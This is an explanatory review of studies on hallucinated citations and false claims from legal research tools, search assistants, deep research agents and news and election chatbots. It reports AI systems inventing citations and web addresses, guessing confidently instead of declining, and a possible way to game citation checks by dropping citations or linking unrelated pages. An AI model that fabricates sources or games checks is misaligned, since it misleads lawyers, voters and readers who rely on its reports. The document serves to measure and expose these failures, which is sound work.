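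Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suggest that it may have written each statement first and then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw marks as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations also removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

Length explains part of Westlaw's higher rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly through the text and Westlaw's tool made them at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of Westlaw's complete answers would contain an error. The actual figure was 44%, so by this rough estimate, length accounts for somewhat less than half of the gap between the two tools.

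### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research in primary sources and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also called the comparison unfair. LexisNexis promoted the study in a post titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

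The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first release, and the team ran the queries from May 23 to 27, 2024, about a month after finishing with the other products. The objection was sound, but Westlaw's hallucination rate turned out to be almost twice that of either product tested in the first version.

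Some of the queries were designed to mislead. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* quotes Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as replying that products "could be more explicit about specific limitations of the system". Readers can use the published counts to check how much these queries affect the results.

| Type of query | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
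|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Place or time | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Simple facts | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

Without the 22 false-premise queries, the hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI is still 17%, and Westlaw's rises slightly to 34%. One could also drop the 30 factual queries, since few lawyers need an AI assistant to find the year of a decision, which raises the rates to 19% for Lexis+ AI and 37% for Westlaw. The false-premise queries therefore did not inflate the results. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions for the rest of the test, which may have inflated the rates, but they argue that lawyers need research tools most for such questions.

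Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes the company's claim that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". The implied error rate of about 10% is closer in meaning to the study's 33% hallucination rate than the 90% is to the study's 42% accuracy rate, which excludes incomplete answers as well as hallucinated ones. The two error rates could both be right if customers ask easier questions than the study did, but the company did not publish its questions or grading.

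Lerner reports that LexisNexis likewise told the trade publication Law360 Pulse that its internal research had found a lower rate. Lerner also quotes Daniel Ho, the senior author of the Stanford-led study, who replied that companies that make such claims have a responsibility to provide evidence, and that independent academics should not have to do this costly work for them.

Part of the dispute is over what "hallucination" means. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. Under that narrow definition, the rates would be much lower than 17% to 33%, though the published totals do not separate invented sources from other errors. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations by answering every query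 with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, a real case but usually an irrelevant one. They also mention a user's report from early 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which would count as hallucinations even under the narrow definition.

### Newer products and later tests

The strongest objection to these results today is their age. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the test, and LexisNexis released a second generation of the product soon afterwards. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis's Protégé came out in January 2025 and a new Westlaw product, CoCounsel, in August 2025, and advises caution in applying the old figures to them. A federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in 2026, so the newer tools still make mistakes, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

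The largest later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the benchmarking company Vals AI. It tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions, which a group of lawyers also answered as a baseline. Accuracy, meaning a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements, made up half of the overall score. The company's first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarizing documents but not legal research.

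All four products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). In a press release, Alexi reported its own accuracy as 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the products had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions.

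An accuracy of 80% in the Vals AI test does not imply a hallucination rate of 20% as the Stanford-led team defined it. Vals AI scored the quality of sources separately, so a correct answer with a misleading citation could still score well for accuracy. The two tests also used different questions. The Vals test included a human baseline, which the Stanford-led test lacked. If lawyers also get more than a quarter of such questions wrong, an assistant's error rate looks less alarming, although a lawyer's mistake may be easier to notice than a false statement with a link to a real case.

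Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that none of the market leaders appears in the test's results. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). When vendors can see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, the published scores are likely to be better than those of the market as a whole.

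The figures from 2024 are still in use. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) gives the hallucination rate of commercial legal tools as 17% to 33%. No published test of Protégé or CoCounsel with a comparable design appears to have replaced the 2024 figures, so the current rates of the leading products are unknown.

Demir's own experiment tests a weakness that newer products could share. If a search misses the right case, the model may not recognize that none of the cases it has answers the question. Demir added the option "none of these" to 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir also replaced the correct answer with a similar statement from another case.

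Six general language models still chose one of the wrong cases in 38% to 86% of these 1,670 questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the fewest such errors and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, the most. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong case in 30%, but it also rejected the correct answer in 26% of the questions that had one. The task was deliberately awkward. The models had no search tool, and most ran at a low reasoning setting, so a full research product might do considerably better.

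### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Many people draft legal documents with a general chatbot instead of a legal product. Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had been the default for free ChatGPT users, from GPT-3.5 in 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They collected court filings that contained citations hallucinated by AI and worked backwards to 92 prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt describes a woman's finances and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a recommendation that she be required to pay court fees.

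The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page number. A citation to a real case passed even if the case did not decide what it was cited for, so the rates are lower bounds if such errors also count as hallucinations.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), so newer models do not always fabricate fewer citations. However, the series ends a year ago and does not cover the models people use now.

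Newer models also cite more cases per document, so the number of fabrications per document can grow faster than the fabrication rate. If each model answered each prompt once, the average was about 11 citations per document. With 11 citations and independent errors, about 13% of documents would contain at least one fabrication at a rate of 1.23%, and about 53% would at a rate of 6.57%. The true share could be higher than 53% because newer models cite more than the average, or lower if errors cluster in the same documents.

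The cases that the models cite have also become less famous. Other decisions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases are harder for a reader to check, but they do not seem to explain the later rise in fabrication. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases, and one of them had the lowest fabrication rate.

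The description of the experiment does not state whether the models could search the web. A chatbot that looks up its citations may fabricate far fewer than the same model working from memory, so the results are best read as a comparison of the models behind ChatGPT, not as an established error rate for ChatGPT with search. The 6.57% also cannot be compared with the 17% for Lexis+ AI, which is the share of whole answers with errors and includes misrepresentation.

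### From test questions to users' questions

Preset questions are good for comparisons because every product gets the same task, graders apply the same rules, and researchers can repeat the test when a product changes. To keep their test repeatable, Magesh and colleagues withheld half of their questions and answers from publication so that future models could not memorize them in training.

The overall rate, however, depends on the mix of questions. In the Stanford-led test, 20 queries asked for a well-established rule, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of them and Westlaw's tool on nine. Another 20 asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight of these and Westlaw's tool on five. Westlaw's count was lower partly because its tool gave incomplete answers to 13.

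Suppose a law firm asks only these two kinds of question, and nine in ten are about rules. At the test's rates, Lexis+ AI would hallucinate on 4% of the firm's questions and Westlaw's tool on 43%. If nine in ten were instead about the treatment of earlier decisions, the rates would be 36% and 27%, reversing the ranking. Groups of 20 questions are too small to establish such rates, but the example shows how much a tool's overall rate can depend on the mix of questions.

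The prompts that Liu and colleagues used are similarly limited because they came from filings in which a chatbot had already failed. Real users can also ask follow-up questions or rephrase a query that got a poor answer, which neither test allowed. Magesh and colleagues say they did not intend their figures to estimate the hallucination rate across all legal queries. Only the vendors know what their customers ask, and those questions may change as lawyers learn which answers they can trust.

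## Checks of the sources that search assistants and deep research agents cite

Few of the questions people ask search assistants have a reference answer, but researchers can still check the pages an assistant cites. The easiest check is whether a cited page exists, which software can test for thousands of web addresses at a time.

### Dead links and addresses that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 23,269 web addresses from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents and eight were language models with a search tool. The addresses came from answers that *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) had already collected to 100 research questions, in Chinese and English, on subjects such as finance, science and technology. The results therefore describe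 versions of the systems from around the middle of 2025.

A program first requests each address. It counts the link as dead if the website does not respond or returns any error other than 403, which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors. The program then looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive has a copy from any date, the page once existed and has since disappeared. If it has none, the team counts the address as hallucinated, because it probably never existed.

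| System | Addresses per answer | Never existed | Dead but once real | Never existed, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
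| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0% | 0.2 |

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight search assistants. But Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the combined figure mostly reflects that product's rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every search assistant except the two Claude models. Rao and colleagues suggest that this agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect the product to confirm this.

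A typical Gemini report contained about 15 fabricated web addresses, and a typical OpenAI report contained one or two. OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share of its addresses than GPT-4o with search, but it produced about four times as many fabrications per answer because it cited over ten times as many pages. If the errors were independent, about 77% of the OpenAI agent's reports would contain at least one fabricated address, compared with 30% of GPT-4o's answers. The true shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster.

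None of the dead links from the four GPT search assistants had an archived copy, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that the models were not getting the addresses from search results. But each model had only 18 to 35 dead links. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that it found them through an out-of-date search index.

### How reliable the archive test is

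The paper describes its fabrication rates as lower bounds, but the test can also overcount. It can't distinguish a real page that the archive never saved from an invented one. A failed connection also doesn't always mean that a page is gone. The team used a real browser to reopen 65 addresses from a second set of questions that had failed to connect, and about half led to a site that was working or blocking access.

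Evidence from real conversations suggests that false alarms matter. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They applied a similar archive test, but only to addresses for which the website explicitly reported a missing page. By this test, 1.9% of the 168,510 addresses that ChatGPT cited were hallucinated, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok.

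Of ChatGPT's 3,277 "hallucinated" addresses, 3,190 came from its search results. Most of these were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. The "hallucination" rate was 2.0% for addresses from the search results and 1.0% for the others. If the test mainly detected invented addresses, the rate should be lower for those from the search results.

If 2% of genuine addresses also failed the test in the study by Rao and colleagues, the fabrication rate would fall from 3.5% to about 1.5% for OpenAI's agent, but only to about 11.5% for Gemini's. The correction is rough because the two teams counted different errors and some of the donated conversations date to 2023. It still suggests that Gemini's high rate is real, while the differences among the lowest rates may mean little.

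Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 of the donated prompts to newer models. The test flagged 1 of the 534 addresses that GPT-5.3-chat cited, 6 of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of the flagged Claude addresses came from its search results. Invented addresses therefore appear rare in ordinary search answers from these models, but the experiment did not include deep research agents.

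### Correction with a link checker

Rao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving three models a tool that tests whether a link works and looks up missing pages in the Wayback Machine. The models answered 435 questions from ExpertQA, a collection written by specialists in 32 fields, and could replace bad links before giving a final answer.

| Model | Broken links before | Broken links after |
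|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures cover only links that the tool could confirm as broken. It could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mainly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. In a browser check of 600 such links from an earlier run, 11% were dead, so perhaps another 1% to 2% of all links were dead. The starting rates also depend on the method. GPT-5.1's rate was 8.5% instead of 16.0% on the full set of questions with a different rule for broken links.

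GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, gained much less from the tool. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were still broken because it kept generating addresses that the tool had already flagged. The experiment also did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the text, so a model could improve its score by replacing an invented address with a working link to an unrelated page.

### Why a working link proves little

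*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) tests AI-written investment research. One report stated that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's own case page, which the report cited, gives the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a web address that had never existed. Checking only whether links work would miss the error in the first report and flag the second, even though its claim was true. Overall, readers could not verify 10% to 20% of the claims from their citations.

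A working link may not deliver the cited page. Websites send the code "200 OK" to report success, and many automatic checks test only for that code. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages in October 2026 and found that 20.9% of those that returned this code lacked the page's main content. Some responses contained an empty frame that a browser has to fill in, while others contained a test for robots, a refusal or the site's homepage. A check of a sample suggests that Zhang's automatic labels somewhat overstate the problem.

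Zhang also requested random addresses that did not exist. Of the sites that responded, 13.1% reported success. An invented address on one of these sites would pass the test that Rao and colleagues used, so their method can undercount fabrications as well as overcount them.

Missing content can also distort checks of whether a source supports a claim. Zhang revisited sources that had supported claims in 2023. Among 1,254 claims whose source still returned the success code, 21.9% appeared to have lost their support. After Zhang excluded responses without usable content, the figure was 5.8% of 981 claims. A checker that mistakes a website's robot test for the source will count the claim as the assistant's error, even if the source supports it.

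### Whether the page supports the sentence

Several recent studies had an AI judge compare the text with its sources. They counted different things and tested different groups of systems. One of them, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), examined three open-source deep research systems.

| Study | Systems | Unit | Sample | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models in one research agent | A sentence and its citation | Reports on 130 questions | An AI judge, calibrated on 50 to 100 decisions |
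| Amani and colleagues | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | A single claim | Donated answers and answers to 1,000 prompts | A small model from each platform's own company |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Nvidia AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit | A sentence | 20 questions, up to 10 sentences per component for each | GPT-5 mini |
| Zhan and colleagues | Six deep research agents | A single claim | 100 difficult questions | An entailment model, then DeepSeek-V3.2 for unclear cases |

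Among the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims (77%) and GPT-5 Mini the lowest (39%). Newer versions did not always do better. The share fell from 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 54% for Opus 4.6, and from 59% for GPT-5.2 to 48% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59% for Sonnet 4.6.

Blocked or empty pages probably explain little of this, because they would normally fail the study's relevance check too, and GPT-5.4's citations passed that check 94% of the time. A limit on how much of each page the judge read could explain more. The judge read only the first 5,000 characters when it assessed relevance. If the same limit applied to the support check, it would have rejected claims whose evidence came later in the page.

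The same team also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that the agent could make. With a limit of two calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims, but this fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% with a limit of two to 58% with a limit of 150. At every setting, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were relevant, so checking only links or topics would not have detected the decline. The paper does not state how many citations each percentage is based on. The two-call figures are uncertain because an agent that has made only two calls has few pages to cite.

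Older results on some of the same questions look much better. According to Rao and colleagues, the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench* gave accuracy scores from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The two checks used different systems and procedures, so the difference in scores doesn't show that assistants have become worse since 2025.

The number of citations also depends on what is counted. *DeepResearch Bench* found an average of 111 supported citations per report for Gemini's agent, while Rao and colleagues' figures imply about 92 working web addresses per report. These figures can both be right if the reports cite some pages for several statements.

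In the results from Amani and colleagues, the share of claims counted as supported depends heavily on which sources a checker reads. Only 30% to 46% of all claims had support from the citation directly after them. Many of the others had support from another citation in the same answer. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

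The human check on these figures was also weak. On 30 examples, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, but the annotators agreed with one another only 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17. Each platform had a different judge, which may partly explain the differences between platforms.

### Errors along the search path

To find out where errors begin, Zhan and colleagues checked the agents' visible plans and notes as well as their final reports. They divided each question into conditions, each plan into actions, and the notes and report into claims. If a cited document did not support a claim, they looked for support in everything else the agent had retrieved. If they found it, they counted the error as a misattribution instead of a fabrication.

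| Stage | Error | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An action departs from the user's request | 0.4% to 3.9% of actions |
| Planning | No action addresses one of the user's conditions | 4% to 28% of conditions |
| Notes and report | Nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim | 10% to 15% of claims |
| Notes and report | A document other than the cited one supports the claim | 7% to 21% of claims |

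Grok did not display its plans, so the planning figures cover the other five agents. An overall ranking would hide how the agents differed across types of error. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest conditions and misattributed the fewest claims, but it had the second-highest fabrication rate, at 14.6%. Perplexity had the lowest. The open-source Salesforce agent had a fairly low fabrication rate but the worst results for neglected conditions and misattribution.

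Checking only the final report would miss many of the planning errors. If a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent never searches for that condition, every sentence in the report may match its source even if the report doesn't answer the question. Such a check would also miss relevant evidence that the agent found but ignored. The researchers grouped similar passages and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups in each run. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones, which suggests that they were more likely to use information repeated across sources than equally relevant information that appeared only once or twice.

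The study also included 25 questions that the researchers had altered so that no answer existed. An agent passed a question if it reported this in at least one of two attempts. Gemini never did, OpenAI's agent did for 28% of the questions, and Perplexity's did for 32%. The more cautious Qwen and Salesforce agents reached 72% and 80%, but neither answered any of the 25 comparable questions that did have an answer.

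Two annotators checked the method on 20 other runs, which contained about 8,800 actions, claims and conditions. They disagreed with 71% of the judge's labels at first, and with about 4% after three rounds of changes to its instructions. They appear to have used the same 20 runs in each round, so the judge may be less accurate on new runs.

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors to the separate components of a deep research system. They compared each component's text with the material it had received, so mistakes passed on from an earlier component were not counted against it. Components that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while one that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. Combining sources seems to be much harder than summarizing them one at a time, which may help explain why support fell as Onweller and colleagues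 allowed more searches.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the component that coordinates the work and writes the report. About 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. These shares are approximate because the AI judge used to label errors matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences. The team then told the component to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of summaries. These changes led to a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by their citations.

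### Claims and readers outside the checks

The newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.3, date from the first half of 2026. Zhan and colleagues name the products they tested but not the model versions, so it is hard to tell which of their results still apply.

A check that starts from citations also misses every false statement that has no citation. An assistant could raise its score by removing the citation from a doubtful sentence. Amani and colleagues avoided this problem by checking all the claims in an answer. They found that at least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the assistant had cited or retrieved. Some of these claims may still be true, since a model can draw on its training. For ChatGPT, an AI judge gave the unsupported claims an average of 2.8 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.5 for claims supported by the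 nearest citation.

The donated conversations come closest to ordinary use, but the donors were paid volunteers from a recruitment website and may not represent other users. The researchers analysed the donors' prompts and the assistants' searches and answers, but not what the donors did with the answers, so the data cannot show how often someone opened a bad link, noticed an unsupported claim or copied one into other work.

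## Audits of news and election answers by journalists and watchdogs

News organizations and civic groups audit assistants by asking them questions and grading the answers. Because the graders look beyond the cited pages, they can identify a false statement even if it has no citation. But many audits also count faults that are not hallucinations, such as missing context or a poor choice of sources.

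### The European broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public media organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages about news and current affairs. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities.

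The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The EBU (2025) reports in a press release that 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. These two shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both kinds of problem. Including minor faults, 81% of the answers had some problem, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

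Gemini considerably raised the overall rate of significant issues, which was 45% across the four assistants. Its own rate was 76%, mostly because of sourcing. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing issues, while every other assistant was below 25%. If the four assistants gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35% for significant issues of any kind, so the 45% figure doesn't describe Gemini or its competitors well.

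An answer with no attribution can still be true, so the 31% is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, but it combines invented details with facts from old articles that are no longer true. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists hallucinated sources and links separately from other sourcing faults, but the headline figures do not separate them. Those figures also do not show how many quotations the assistants invented.

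On questions about BBC news, the share of the assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the EBU study. The EBU hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis but does not appear to have published another round, so its figures are for products that are now more than a year old.

### Tracing a news excerpt to its source

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which checked whether eight search assistants could identify articles from excerpts. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. They gave each excerpt to every assistant and asked for the headline,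 publisher, date and web address. They graded the 1,600 answers on whether the article, publisher and address were correct.

The assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, signaled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free equivalents, but also more incorrect ones because they declined less often.

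Many of the wrong answers named a real article that was not the source. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. CJR counted invented addresses together with broken ones, but later studies used web archives to tell them apart.

Some of the publishers block the crawlers that the assistants use to collect web pages. The researchers did not expect an assistant to identify every article from these publishers, but expected it to decline or express doubt when it could not. They ran each query only once and acknowledge that the task may not resemble typical use. The test is good evidence that search assistants in early 2025 tended to guess when they could not find a source, but much weaker evidence of how often they got ordinary news questions wrong.

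### False claims already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited chatbots since 2024. Each round uses ten false claims spreading online. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard writes three prompts for each claim, so each chatbot answers 30 prompts. One prompt asks about the claim neutrally, one assumes it is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

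In September 2025, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reported that the share of chatbot answers repeating a false claim had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. The share of prompts that the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to a NewsGuard passage quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The table adds results from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and the July 2025 edition of NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor*. Its last column is calculated from the others.

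| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no response | Repeated it, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 30% | 29% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

Among prompts that the chatbots answered, the rate of false answers rose from 26% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, far less than a doubling. The first round had a higher rate than either. Much of the reported increase came from chatbots answering prompts they would previously have declined. That still matters to a user who receives a false answer, but it doesn't show that the chatbots had become twice as bad at recognizing false claims.

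The rate also moves too quickly to reflect only changes in the products. It rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, when NewsGuard was using a new set of claims each month. In June, the "fail rate", which counts non-responses as well as false answers, was 40%. NewsGuard (2025) attributed the June figure to breaking news about which reliable information was scarce. With only ten claims in a round, one or two unusually convincing hoaxes can affect every chatbot's result.

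NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. The January edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" for 11 chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, but its public summary of that round gives no rate.

A chatbot that repeats a hoax has usually not invented the claim, and may even cite a real page that makes it. Scarce reporting is not the only cause, since the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

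Newer chatbots handled another set of hoaxes much better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NewsGuard and the US public radio network NPR wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. They asked in one question why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026).

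### AI answers above search results

Google shows many users an AI Overview, a generated answer with links, above the ordinary results. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested this feature in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded it from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Oumi used 4,326 searches based on OpenAI's difficult SimpleQA questions.

Oumi scored correctness and support separately. Its software opened Google in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the text of the linked pages. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly. It used HallOumi++, its own hallucination detection model, to check whether the linked text supported each claim.

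| Measure | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

The October figure in the last row is calculated from the two above it. The overviews became more accurate after the upgrade, but users could confirm fewer of them from the links. In February, the linked text supported 67% of individual claims. The correctness score covers only the answer to the question, so an overview could be marked correct even if it contained a false statement about something else.

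*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, gives examples of different failures. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links contained no opening date, one was inexact, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. For a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, the overview linked to a hall of fame's list of members but wrongly said he was not on it. In a separate experiment, the journalist Thomas Germain published a fake ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. A day later, Google repeated the ranking. That answer would pass a check of whether the cited page supports it, because the false information came from the page.

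Oumi's figures probably overstate somewhat how often the overviews lack support. The startup compared the overviews only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so it counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the same page. It also left out searches for which it could not retrieve those passages. To validate HallOumi++, the team checked its judgments on 25 accurate overviews by hand and found error rates of 0% and about 3%. The result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a noticeably higher error rate.

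Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a corrected version made by Google. This largely answers the first objection but not the second, because both versions consist of difficult trivia.

The second objection weakens the study's most widely repeated figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The calculation assumes that the average search is as hard as a SimpleQA question and that every search produces an overview, though Oumi's own software had to allow for searches that showed none.

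### Voting rules, and which system the testers reached

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

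The accuracy figures come from a sample of the October answers. In that sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, including about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven products, the other four averaged about 7%. Across all seven products, 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

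The assistants also failed to answer voting questions more often in Spanish than in English. Refusals, errors and blank responses made up 32% of the Spanish results, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A rate calculated only from completed answers would omit these failures.

McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes an objection from Anthropic. The researchers did part of their work through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive.

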